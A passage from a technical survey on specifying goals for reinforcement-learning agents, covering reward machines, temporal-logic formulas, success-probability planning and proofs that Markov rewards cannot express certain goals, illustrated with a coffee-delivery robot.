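Under the ordered formula, the robot must avoid stepping on plants only until the errand is over. A permanent ban would be written □¬plant, and no finite run can confirm it, since the robot could still step on a plant later. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses only co-safe formulas, which a finite run can settle as true. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true and 0 at every other step.

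They also rewrite the formula during the run so that it contains only what remains to be done. Once the robot has coffee, the ordered formula shrinks to "no plant until mail, then no plant until the office". After the mail, it shrinks to "no plant until the office". If the robot steps on a plant, the formula becomes "false". Like the machine state, the shrinking formula keeps track of what the robot has already done.

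Camacho and colleagues translate formulas into reward machines. Software turns a formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula, then attaches rewards to the automaton's transitions. They want reward machines to serve as a common format, so that designers can use the same learning algorithms whichever of several languages they write in. In the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, though they report that existing tools work well in practice. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, also compile their language into a reward function, and their compiler adds intermediate rewards to help the agent learn.

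Some goals never end, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee. For these, Jackermeier and colleagues use Büchi automata, which accept a run if it returns to an accepting state infinitely often. They train a single policy to follow many formulas, including some it wasn't trained on. At each point the policy receives the remaining steps as pairs of conditions, one to reach and one to avoid. For the robot, the sequence would be coffee while avoiding mail and plants, then mail while avoiding plants, then the office while avoiding plants. Since the policy has the whole sequence as input, it can account for the mail while the robot is still fetching the coffee.

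### Connecting the words to the world

A robot can use a formula about coffee only if it can tell when it has coffee. In the office grid, the labelling function is easy to write because the simulator records what is on every square. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, point out that people normally have to write a new one for each environment and task. Their machines replace the labelling function with conditions on the agent's raw observations. An arrow might be labelled "x = 3 and y = 5" instead of "coffee". In their tests, this worked as well as existing reward machines. Such conditions are easy to write for a pair of coordinates but much harder for a camera image.

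In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) learn the labelling function from data instead. They train a classifier on recordings of runs in which each moment has the correct labels. The agent can then take any reward machine that uses the same vocabulary, run it on the classifier's output and calculate its own rewards. In tests in a grid world with images and on a simulated robot arm, the agents learned some behaviours that never appeared in the recordings. However, classifier errors can make the rewards wrong. If the classifier mistakes tea for coffee, the robot gets a full reward for delivering tea, even though the formula is correct.

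### Goals written as programs

The languages described so far express order well but make scoring awkward to express. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) combines order and scoring. The researchers showed people a simulated child's bedroom and asked them to invent single-player games, collecting 98 in total. In one, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The researchers then translated each game by hand into a small programming language.

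Every program in this language has a section of "preferences", which use terms such as "then" and "until" to describe what should happen, and a section of scoring rules. Some also have setup instructions or conditions for ending the game. A computer can run the program on a record of someone's behaviour to get a score. The coffee-and-mail errand could have the preference "holds coffee, then holds mail, then is in the office" and a scoring rule that gives 10 points for a full delivery and 3 for coffee alone. This keeps the list's visible order and also sets the value of a partial delivery.

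The games give some evidence that people build goals out of reusable parts. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all structures in the programs, while half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. The games are weaker evidence about whether people naturally attach numbers to their goals, because the instructions asked for games with a score. Davidson and colleagues also say their translations probably lost something.

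### Planning with probabilities of success

Options, managers, reward machines and scoring programs all still use a reward somewhere. Ringstrom and Schrater's *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* replaces the reward with two functions. The goal function f_g(x, a) is the probability that taking action a in state x achieves the goal. The constraint function f_c(x, a) is the probability that doing so breaks no constraint. For "get coffee", f_g is 1 at the coffee machine and 0 elsewhere, while f_c is 0 on the plant squares and 1 on ordinary floor. The method also treats the other subtasks' goals as constraints, so f_c is 0 at the mail room and the robot won't pick up the mail by accident.

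The method then finds the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal without breaking a constraint. That probability, κ*, satisfies

$$\kappa^*(x) = \max_a \Big[\, f_g f_c + (1-f_g)\, f_c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, \kappa^*(x') \,\Big]$$

where f_g and f_c both depend on x and a. The first term is the probability of succeeding now. The second is the probability that the agent has neither succeeded nor failed yet, times the probability that it succeeds later.

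At the fork beside the plants, the robot has a 10% chance of slipping if it passes them, so passing has a κ of 0.9 and going around has a κ of 1. The robot therefore goes around no matter how long the detour is, whereas under the reward table a detour was worth at most ten extra steps. Time matters only when choosing between actions that are equally likely to succeed. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that this leads to overly cautious policies and are working on a version that can be calibrated for risk.

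For each subtask, the method also records where and when the policy is likely to end, with successes and failures kept apart. This is what allows it to chain subtasks. Leaving time aside, let χ₁(x′ | x) be the probability that the first option, started in x, ends in x′. The prediction for option 1 followed by option 2 is

$$\chi_{12}(x'' \mid x) = \sum_{x'} \chi_2(x'' \mid x')\,\chi_1(x' \mid x)$$

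Suppose the office has two coffee machines. The coffee option ends at the east machine with probability 0.60, at the west machine with probability 0.35 and on a plant with probability 0.05. The mail option succeeds with probability 0.98 from the east machine and 0.90 from the west one. The robot therefore gets both items with probability 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.903. If the office option then succeeds with probability 0.95, the whole list succeeds with probability 0.858. The remaining 0.142 is the probability that the robot ends on a plant, with 0.050 on the way to the coffee, 0.047 on the way to the mail and 0.045 on the way to the office.

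The planner chooses a sequence by searching through orders of the options and dropping any branch that breaks a rule. The robot could carry out its three subtasks in six orders, but only coffee, then mail, then office completes the errand. Each option needs a policy only for the 108 squares, because a separate part of the model tracks what the robot is holding.

In Ringstrom and Schrater's example, a honey badger must deliver honey and flowers to a friend who lives beyond the mountains. The badger needs a key to open the mountain pass, and a sleeping bear guards the key. It must get the key before the honey or flowers, because their smell would wake the bear. It also has to avoid fire and drink at a lake often enough to stay alive, and each move goes in the intended direction only 95% of the time. The best plan the search finds completes the task with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint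 with probability 0.7. The accompanying maps show how failures, including runs that end in the fire, build up from one subtask to the next. They also show an alternative plan in which the badger is certain to die of thirst.

Even the best plan has a 70% chance of failure, perhaps partly because the order of subtasks is fixed in advance. Each option's policy reacts to slips, but the badger can't switch to a different subtask if one takes too long. Ringstrom and Schrater leave finding plans that adapt in this way to future work.

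The search can also grow very quickly. In another example, an agent has to earn $10 by repeating a three-part taxi job ten times. With three options at each of 30 steps, the search tree has 3³⁰ branches, about 200 trillion. If the agent can also treat the whole job as a single action, a tree that reaches $10 in ten decisions has 4¹⁰ branches, about a million. The method also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, whereas Q-learning can start without one.

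### How much reward is left

Whether this last method avoids reward depends on what counts as a reward. The designer writes no rewards and the agent receives none, but the equation for κ* has the same form as the Bellman equation, with f_g f_c in place of the reward and (1 − f_g) f_c in place of the discount. For the whole coffee-and-mail errand, the equation gives the same values as the robot's reward table with a discount factor of 1. A designer who wanted only the highest probability of success could therefore use an ordinary reward instead.

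The larger difference is the record of where, when and how each subtask ends, which a value function doesn't contain. Ringstrom and Schrater show that someone who starts from a reward can still recover that record in a simple setting, but has to find the best policy and then separately calculate where it leads.

| Approach | Where the subtasks are | What remains of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Options | In the policy | The task reward trains the higher policy, and each option may have its own reward |
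| Manager and worker | In the policy | The manager learns from the task reward and the worker from a reward for reaching subgoals |
| Reward machines and temporal logic | In the specification | The machine or formula produces the reward |
| Success probabilities and chained predictions | In the planning model | None, though the success probability has the form of a value |

Many systems combine these approaches. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues built a learner with a separate option for each transition of a reward machine. The option for moving from "nothing yet" to "has coffee" is trained on the machine's own reward, plus a bonus when the machine makes that transition and a penalty when it moves to any other state. With a bonus of 1 and a penalty of −1, the option receives 1 for picking up coffee and −1 for picking up the mail or stepping on a plant. The higher-level policy is trained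 on the machine's reward alone. The designer specifies a sequence of subtasks, and the agent learns a policy for each one by maximising reward.

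## Goals that a reward on single steps cannot state

The coffee-and-mail robot's subtasks can be turned into rewards because its state, or the reward machine running alongside it, records what the robot has already picked up. Without that record, some ordinary goals cannot be expressed as a reward, as Abel and colleagues proved for rewards that depend only on the current step. Other goals cannot be expressed as a reward even when the record is complete.

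### Three notions of a task

Whether a reward can express a task depends on how much the word "task" covers. Abel and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and policies that involve no randomness, and they define a task in three ways:

| Notion of task | What the designer supplies | When a reward expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable policies | A split of all policies into good and bad | All good policies have the same value from the start, and every bad policy has a lower one |
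| Policy ordering | A ranking of policies, possibly with gaps | The values of the policies follow the ranking |
| Trajectory ordering | A ranking of runs of a fixed length | The returns of the runs follow the ranking |

A looser version of acceptable policies lets the good ones differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every bad one. A trajectory ordering can express a goal with a fallback, such as reaching the target safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty.

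All of these definitions can describe more than the best behaviour, which matters for an agent that never finds it. For example, on a grid with a target and a fire, naming the best route doesn't determine whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

If a task were only a single best policy, a suitable reward would always exist. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) construct one by giving a reward of 0 for doing what the policy does and −1 for anything else. But the designer would already need to know the right policy, which would leave the agent little to learn.

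### Two desks and two drinks

The simplest interesting goal that a reward on single steps cannot state needs only two states with two actions each. Suppose a robot stops at desk A and then desk B on every run, and leaves either coffee or tea at each. Its state consists only of the desk it is at. The designer wants it to leave one coffee and one tea, and doesn't mind which desk gets which.

Call coffee action 1 and tea action 2, and let V₁₂ be the value of leaving coffee at A and tea at B. The designer wants both mixed policies (V₁₂ and V₂₁) to rank above both matching ones (V₁₁ and V₂₂). Since the reward r depends only on the desk and the drink, the value of any policy is

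$$V_{ij} = r_A(i) + \gamma\, r_B(j)$$

Adding the two matching policies gives

$$V_{11} + V_{22} = r_A(1) + \gamma r_B(1) + r_A(2) + \gamma r_B(2) = V_{12} + V_{21}$$

No single-step reward can make both mixed policies better than both matching ones. That would require V₁₂ > V₁₁ and V₂₁ > V₂₂, so V₁₂ + V₂₁ would be greater than V₁₁ + V₂₂, but the two sums are equal. For example, a reward of 1 for coffee at A and 1 for tea at B makes coffee-then-tea the best policy but tea-then-coffee the worst.

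The same proof works for any two states if the choice of action in one doesn't affect how often the agent visits the other. The weights 1 and γ become the expected discounted number of visits to each state. If the reward also depends on the next state, r is the average reward over next states.

The strict and loose versions of acceptable policies give different results when the designer objects only to leaving tea at both desks. The strict version requires the other three policies to have equal values, but the equation then gives the fourth the same value, so no reward can make it worse than the others. Under the loose version, a reward of 1 for each coffee is enough, because the three acceptable policies then have values 1 + γ, 1 and γ, and leaving tea at both desks has value 0.

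Even if the first drink affects where the robot goes next, no reward on single steps can express this goal. Abel and colleagues state that this holds for every way the environment might respond to actions and for every discount factor. Any policy that falls short of the optimum can be changed in a single state so that it is at least as good as before from every starting point. Changing one drink in a mixed policy always produces a matching one, so if either mixed policy falls short, some matching policy is at least as good as that mixed policy. If neither falls short, both drinks are optimal at each desk, so the matching policies are optimal too.

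Similarly, no reward on single steps can express "always walk in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. The acceptable policies are all north, all south, all east and all west. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is itself optimal, so a robot that goes north from some squares and east from others would also be optimal. For the same reason, no such reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

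These examples show that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho later summarized the result as if every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, a reward can express any choice of acceptable policies.

### Testing whether a reward exists

A designer doesn't have to find such proofs by hand. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or correctly reports that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with the expected discounted visits as weights. For a set of acceptable policies, it works like this:

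1. List the acceptable policies and the "fringe", which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Calculate how often each of these policies visits each state and takes each action.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above 0, those rewards express the task.

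Checking only the fringe is enough because any sequence of one-state improvements from a bad policy to an optimal one must pass through it. For the two desks, the fringe is the two matching policies, and the largest possible ε is 0.

The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and listed policies, but the list itself can be too long to be practical. The office with 432 states has about 10²⁶⁰ deterministic policies, and a loosely worded errand could make a huge number of them acceptable. The algorithm also needs to know how the environment responds to actions. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

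They also tested how common the failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets are a poor guide to what designers want, but the result suggests that the example of the two desks is not a rare exception.

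### Fairness, risk and the way back

Skalse and Abate instead start from three kinds of goal that people plausibly have: trading off several objectives, avoiding risk, and keeping options open. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy.

If any Markov reward reproduces a designer's ranking of policies with several objectives, then a weighted sum of those objectives provably does too. Suppose a robot serves coffee on two floors, and the designer judges it by the average number of cups on the worse-served floor. Serving ten cups upstairs and none downstairs is then no better than serving nobody, so the weight on upstairs cups must be 0. By the same argument, the weight on downstairs cups must be 0. But with both weights at 0, serving six cups on each floor is also no better than serving nobody, although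 the designer prefers it. No Markov reward can therefore reproduce this ranking. Equal weights would correctly rank six cups on each floor above ten and none, since 12 is more than 10, but they would also rank ten and none above serving nobody.

Risk causes a different problem. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the sure 5. Economists often model such caution with a utility that grows more slowly than the amount earned, such as the square root of that amount. With the square root, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an average utility of 1.66.

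This preference depends on what the agent already has. With 100 in hand, the sure 5 gives a utility of √105 = 10.247, and the gamble averages 10.268, so the gamble is now better. A Markov reward can't change with the running total unless the total is in the state. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this limit for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs alike, the return under one is the return under the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. So no Markov reward's return can be the square root of another's. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the total so far.

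Their example of keeping options open is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". They call such goals modal, a term from philosophy for what is possible or necessary as opposed to what happens. Suppose a robot has to fetch paper from one of two storerooms, and the run ends when it picks up the paper. Two buildings have the same floor plan, but the door of the nearer storeroom locks behind the robot only in the first. The designer wants the robot to use the far storeroom in the first building and the near one in the second.

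The robot passes through the same squares and takes the same actions in both buildings, so any fixed reward on those steps gives the same returns and ranks the two storerooms the same way in both. In one building that ranking is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal goal always has a matching reward in any one known environment, but that no single reward matches it in all environments unless the modal part makes no difference. To write the reward for one building, the designer has to work out where the robot could get stuck, which defeats much of the purpose of letting it learn.

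### Instructions about the order of subtasks

Qian and colleagues apply a similar argument to subtasks. They compare flat rewards, which depend on the state and the action, with two-level rewards, in which the manager's reward also depends on the previous subtask. In iTHOR, a simulated home that is one of their test environments, the designer wants a robot to alternate between moving apples and eggs from a table to a sink. After the robot has delivered one of each, the kitchen looks the same whichever came first, but the robot should take an apple next only if it has just delivered an egg. A flat reward gives the same action the same value in both cases, while the manager's reward can differ because the previous subtask was different.

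Their proof also uses a case where two different subtasks lead to the same state and the designer wants a different continuation after each. The same limit applies to instructions about how to carry out a particular subtask, such as avoiding a stool only while dealing with eggs.

The researchers then tested whether a language model, GPT-4o, could write suitable rewards from English instructions. It wrote 24 candidates for each method and environment. The researchers trained agents on the valid candidates and kept the policies that still completed the task. They counted a policy as expert-level if it got the highest possible score for following the instruction.

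| Environment | Wanted order | Expert-level with two-level rewards | Expert-level with flat rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: deliver food and medical supplies | Finish one type before starting the other | 76.92% (10 of 13) | 12.50% (1 of 8) |
| iTHOR: move apples and eggs to the sink | Alternate between the two | 87.50% (7 of 8) | 0% |
| Kitchen: make a salad | Chop tomato, then onion, then lettuce | 92.86% (13 of 14) | 10.00% (1 of 10) |

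Qian and colleagues report percentages, and the counts in brackets are the smallest that fit them. A difference of one policy would change the two-level figure for Rescue World by about 8 points, so the decimals mean little. The gaps between two-level and flat rewards are still large, and they would remain if the failed candidates were counted. In the Kitchen, 13 of the 24 two-level candidates led to expert-level policies, compared with one of the 24 flat ones. Qian and colleagues attribute the single success for flat rewards in Rescue World to coincidence. An agent given no instruction about order did about as well, succeeding in one run out of five.

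The Kitchen result differs from the other two because a flat reward can express the preference there. The state shows which ingredients the agent has already chopped, so the reward needs no extra memory. When experts wrote the rewards by hand, both flat and two-level rewards led to perfect chopping order in the Kitchen, whereas flat rewards never produced expert-level order in Rescue World or iTHOR. GPT-4o, however, had difficulty writing a flat reward for the Kitchen. A two-level reward can check whether "Chop Onion" follows "Chop Tomato", but a flat one has to identify the vegetable from coordinates and movements, and only one flat candidate did this correctly.

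People also find rewards hard to write. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, cite a review of published rewards for self-driving cars. Even under the most risk-averse of these rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for drunk teenage drivers would count as acceptable.

Qian and colleagues also recruited 40 people online to rate the agents, and kept the answers of the 30 who passed attention checks, 15 each for Rescue World and the Kitchen. Participants read the instructions, watched videos without knowing which kind of reward each agent was trained on, and rated how well the agent followed the instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. For order, agents trained on two-level rewards averaged 4.76 in Rescue World, against 2.42 for the others, and 4.47 against 1.70 in the Kitchen.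 Ratings for avoiding danger zones in Rescue World were similar for both, which fits the theory, because the state shows whether the robot is carrying something. The videos showed only policies that completed the task, drawn from the same small pool. The ratings therefore confirm that viewers could see the difference in order, but they add little evidence about how often each method works.

### Adding memory to the state

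One objection is that most of these failures come from a badly chosen state. If the state at desk B records which drink the robot left at desk A, the reward can be 1 when the second drink is different and 0 otherwise. Both mixed policies are then worth γ, and both matching policies are worth 0. For "always walk in the same direction", the state only needs to record the first direction.

The same fix works for any finite set of subtasks, as long as something detects when each one is finished. A reward machine can have a state for every order in which the agent might have completed subtasks so far, and the designer can choose the reward for each completed order. In a mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches the marketplace receives a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum.

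If an agent has to remember every subtask it has completed, and in what order, the number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of subtasks. With eight different subtasks, each done at most once, there are 109,601 histories, counting every order of every subset. Most instructions require remembering far less. In Rescue World, recording the type of the last delivery would be enough.

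Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that they take the environment, including its states, as given. They add that rewards depending on the whole history are hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with length. These are good reasons to study Markov rewards, but they don't show that no reward can express goals about order.

The objection also changes how to interpret Qian and colleagues' results. Their manager chooses each subtask based on the state and the previous subtask, which serves as a small added memory. But they told GPT-4o not to write rewards that store anything between steps. One flat reward it wrote for Rescue World sets the last delivered item to −1, with a comment that the real value is "to be inferred from context". The experiments therefore compare a reward that has one useful piece of memory with a reward that has none.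 The subtasks provided a convenient choice of what to remember, but the experiments don't show that subtasks can express an order that a reward with memory can't.

Memory can also deal with some attitudes to risk. Ávila Pires and colleagues add a running total of past rewards, which they call the stock, to the state. Without discounting, the designer can then pay the change in utility on each step:

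$$\tilde r_{t+1} = f(c_{t+1}) - f(c_t)$$

Here c is the running total and f is the utility, such as the square root. Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final total minus the utility of the starting total. An agent with nothing gets 2.24 for the sure 5 and an average of 1.66 for the gamble, so it takes the sure 5. An agent with 100 gets 0.247 for the sure 5 and an average of 0.268 for the gamble, so it gambles. With discounting, the method needs further conditions on f, and the theorem doesn't cover the square root, which is infinitely steep at zero.

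A complete memory lets the designer score each run as a whole, but a policy's value is still the average of those scores. Suppose the designer wants a policy that never ends a run with a loss and considers all other policies equally unacceptable. If a run scores 0 when it ends in a loss and 1 otherwise, a policy with a 1% chance of a loss averages 0.99 and one that always loses averages 0, but the designer wants the two to rank equally. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward can express this goal, even with the running total in the state. They also show that an algorithm that tracks the whole distribution of returns can optimise the goal when runs have a fixed maximum length.

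Adding memory to the state doesn't solve the problem of strict priorities either, because recording a broken plant doesn't supply a penalty large enough at every level of risk. Whether memory helps with fairness between the two floors depends on what the designer means by fairness. If the robot should serve both floors evenly on each run, the state can count the cups and the reward can be 1 whenever the lower count rises. If the floors only need equal averages over many runs, a memory of the current run doesn't help. Memory also doesn't help with the locked storeroom, because the robot's history up to the moment it picks up the paper is the same in both buildings.

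### Whether the remaining goals are reasonable

Goals about order and caution about the final total violate only temporal γ-indifference, which adding memory can restore. Several of the remaining goals violate older conditions for rational preferences. Strict priorities violate continuity. Fairness of averages violates independence, much as a parent does who would rather flip a coin than choose which of two children gets the only sweet. A defender of rewards could argue that a designer should reconsider goals that violate these older conditions.

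This reply somewhat weakens the case for strict priorities. An agent that estimates risks by trial and error will almost never find two policies exactly tied on safety, so speed would hardly ever affect its choice. Some algorithms therefore allow a little slack in the first objective, which brings back the trade-off that the designer wanted to exclude. Shakerinava and colleagues defend strict priorities but accept that these suit only objectives that the designer can't trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

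A goal that breaks a condition isn't always hard to pursue. With strict priorities, one policy is still best from every starting state, but with a risk budget there may be no such policy, because how much risk the robot can take on the way depends on where it starts. Shakerinava and colleagues trace this difference to independence, which risk budgets violate and strict priorities don't. The case against fairness of averages is weaker than the case against either of these goals, because many people think a fair lottery is better than simply picking a winner.

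Keeping the way back open is the hardest of these goals to dismiss. It need not break any of the conditions, since a matching reward exists for each building, but the designer doesn't know which building the robot will be in. That uncertainty is a normal reason for using a learning agent. Skalse and Abate add that such goals could make robots safer when the risks in a simulator differ slightly from the real ones, because a robot that stays away from risky places has more room for error than one that avoids only accidents.

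They sketch a way to train for this but haven't tested it. The agent would learn a second value function that estimates how easily it could return to the start from each state, and its reward would depend on that estimate. It would still maximise a reward, but that reward would change as the agent learned about the building. Writing the goal as a sequence of subtasks in linear temporal logic wouldn't help, because formulas in that logic, like ordinary rewards, describe only what happens during a run.

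## Goals that subtask sequences cannot state

The plain list of subtasks for the coffee-and-mail robot leaves out much that a designer may care about, such as how full the cup should be, how often the robot should repeat the errand, how much risk to the plants is acceptable, and what to do if the mail room is locked. Researchers have built richer languages that keep the subtasks and fill some of these gaps, but they usually require a larger machine or make the learning problem harder.

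### Counting and retracing steps

A reward machine, the finite automaton that tracks finished subtasks, can express goals that a list of subtasks can't. The designer can add a branch for the locked mail room and give that ending a smaller reward. The machine can also count to a fixed number, with one state for each coffee delivered. But it can't express "collect as many empty cups as you delivered coffees" if the number of coffees has no upper limit, because the machine has only finitely many states. The patterns that a finite automaton can recognise are called regular languages.

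*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the automaton. One counter is enough for the cups. It goes up with each coffee and down with each cup, and the robot has finished when the counter returns to zero. With two counters, the automaton can imitate any computer program, so a designer can specify any pattern of events that a program can recognise. The drawback is that the agent has to learn what to do for every combination of counter values.

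Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack instead, which is a pile of symbols where the machine can read only the top one. Their example is an agent that must find treasure in a maze and leave by the same path in reverse:

1. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack.
2. When the agent reaches the treasure, the machine switches to a new state.
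3. On the way out, each move must be the opposite of the move on top of the stack, which the machine then removes.
4. The agent has finished when it reaches the exit with every move undone.

One counter can't do this, because the order of the moves matters as well as their number. A stack is therefore more powerful than one counter, though less powerful than two.

The stack can make the agent's policy enormous. With four directions and up to 20 moves, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks, and a policy that depends on the whole stack needs an entry for each of them in every state. Varricchione and colleagues also define policies that use only the top few symbols. In the maze, one symbol is enough to choose the best move, which leaves five cases: four directions and an empty stack. They give a test for when such a policy can perform as well as one that uses the whole stack. Counters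 can't be simplified this way on a closely related task, repeating a string of 0s and 1s backwards, where the number of counter combinations grows exponentially with the length of the string.

If every run has a maximum length, as most training runs do, there are only finitely many possible histories, so an ordinary reward machine could have a state for each one. In practice, counters and stacks mainly make the specification shorter, and sometimes make the policy smaller.

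### Stored values and measurements

Sometimes a later subtask depends on something the robot finds out on the way, such as a room number on an envelope. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, use a language designed to check software while it runs, which can store a value and use it later. In one of their examples, an agent that moves north by some distance must next move south by the same distance. In another, the agent must take one action if a reading is above 2 and a different action otherwise.

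The language also has four verdicts instead of two: true, currently true, currently false and false. A permanent ban on stepping on plants is "currently true" if the robot has obeyed it so far, because the robot could still break it. Since a stored value can be any number, the corresponding machine may have infinitely many states. Donnelly and colleagues let the agent see what remains of the task, which was hidden in an earlier system, and their agents were more effective at learning tasks that depend on the past.

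Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, extend the conditions that a temporal-logic formula can contain. Their example is a warehouse robot that must pick up a particular box. The robot has to be within a distance r of the box at (x₀, y₀), the box must have the right label, and it must weigh less than 10:

$$(x-x_0)^2+(y-y_0)^2<r^2\ \wedge\ i=\text{“H123”}\ \wedge\ \text{weight}<10$$

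In ordinary temporal logic, a programmer would have to write a labelling function for a symbol such as "at the box". Here a general-purpose solver checks the formula directly. The full logic is so expressive that some questions about its formulas are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always answer them. Olivieri and colleagues therefore use a restricted version that translates into ordinary automata. In that version, a true-or-false symbol could replace each condition, so the designer can describe a single moment in more detail but can't express new kinds of order.

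### Deadlines and degrees of success

The languages above describe the order of events but not the time between them. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines. In its taxi example, the agent gets more reward for driving slowly but has to pick up the passenger by time 14. Before each action, the agent chooses how long to wait.

The machine can penalize waiting at a rate that depends on where the agent is. Roy and colleagues compare two runs with the same moves, at a discount factor of 0.9. The return is 6.4 when the agent waits for one unit of time where the penalty is 1, and 5.1 when it waits where the penalty is 4. When time passes in whole units, the extra memory stays finite, because a clock's exact reading no longer matters once it exceeds the largest number in the machine's conditions.

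Signal temporal logic combines deadlines with measurements, as in "keep the coffee above 60 degrees and reach the office within five minutes". Its robustness score measures the margin by which a run meets the condition. For the temperature alone, robustness is the lowest reading minus 60, so a run with a lowest reading of 63 degrees scores 3. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates such formulas into automata with a clock. The agent uses the automaton's active positions and clock readings as its memory, so it doesn't need a record of the whole run.

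If the reward is robustness, the margin by which a run meets or misses the condition, the agent may learn a policy that usually fails. Suppose coffee must stay at 60 degrees or above. One policy always delivers coffee whose lowest temperature is 61, a margin of 1. Under another, the lowest temperature is 80 on 30% of runs and 55 on the rest, for an average margin of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5. The second policy has the higher average robustness, even though it breaks the rule on 70% of runs. Bozkurt and colleagues instead maximise the probability of meeting the condition. They still give margins some influence by assuming that measurements contain random errors, so a run with a wide margin is more likely to count as a success.

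*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives every formula a value between 0 and 1. "Eventually" takes the highest value reached during the run, "always" takes the lowest, and two parts joined by "and" take the lower of their two values. A half-full cup could then count as 0.5. This takes little computation, since the size of the machine grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

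However, these rules contain trade-offs that the designer may not have intended. If the coffee scores 0.7 and the mail scores 0.3, the two together score 0.3, and filling the cup to the brim doesn't change the combined score. The designer can instead write several formulas and give each a weight, for example 7 for the full errand and 3 for coffee alone. These weights determine what the robot should give up when the mail room is locked, but the designer must again specify how much each outcome is worth.

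### Seventeen languages compared

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 formalisms for stating a goal by the rankings of policies each can express. One formalism covers another if, in every finite environment, it can express every ranking that the other can. They determine whether this holds for every pair of formalisms, in both directions.

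The table adapts four of their results to the robot. "No" means that in at least one small environment, the language can't produce the desired ranking.

| Goal | Reward on single steps | Reward machine | Linear temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one coffee and one tea, at either desk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coffee is better than tea, and tea is better than nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Never step on a plant, however long the run | No | No | Yes |
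| Bring coffee on at least half of all runs, with no other preference | No | No | No |

Reward machines can express every goal that single-step rewards can, because a machine with one state always applies the same reward function and is therefore an ordinary reward. A machine with more states can also express the coffee-and-tea goal, because its state can record which drink the robot left first.

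Temporal logic can't express the three-way ranking because a formula is either true or false of a run. The value of a policy is the probability that its run makes the formula true. If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, each policy has only one possible run, so its value is 1 or 0, and three such policies can't have three different values. An ordinary reward can rank them, for example with 1 for coffee, 0 for tea and −1 for nothing. With temporal logic, a designer can require coffee or accept either drink, but can't make tea the second choice.

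Reward machines fail on the word "never" because their values change smoothly. Suppose a robot works beside a plant forever and has the same small chance of stepping on it at every step. Under the formula "never step on a plant", a robot with no chance of slipping has a value of 1. Any other robot has a value of 0, since over an infinite run it will slip eventually. With a discounted penalty of 1 for the first slip, the expected loss depends on the chance of slipping:

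| Chance of slipping at each step | Expected loss at γ = 0.99 | Probability of never slipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

As the chance of a slip shrinks, the first slip tends to come later, when discounting has reduced its penalty to almost nothing. The loss therefore shrinks towards 0 without a jump. Subramani and colleagues prove that the value under any reward machine also changes without a jump as the chance shrinks. If a machine gave all the careless robots the same value, it would therefore have to give that value to the perfectly careful robot too.

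This limitation matters less than it may seem. With a penalty, the careful robot still scores best, and a robot with a 0.01% chance of slipping scores higher than one with a 1% chance, as most designers would want. The formula rates those two robots as equally bad. The jump also disappears if runs have a maximum length. Over 1,000 steps, for example, a robot with a 0.1% chance of slipping per step avoids the plant 37% of the time.

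The goal of bringing coffee on at least half of all runs defeats both languages, for a simple reason. Let c be the score of a run with coffee and t the score of a run without it. A robot that brings coffee with probability p has the value
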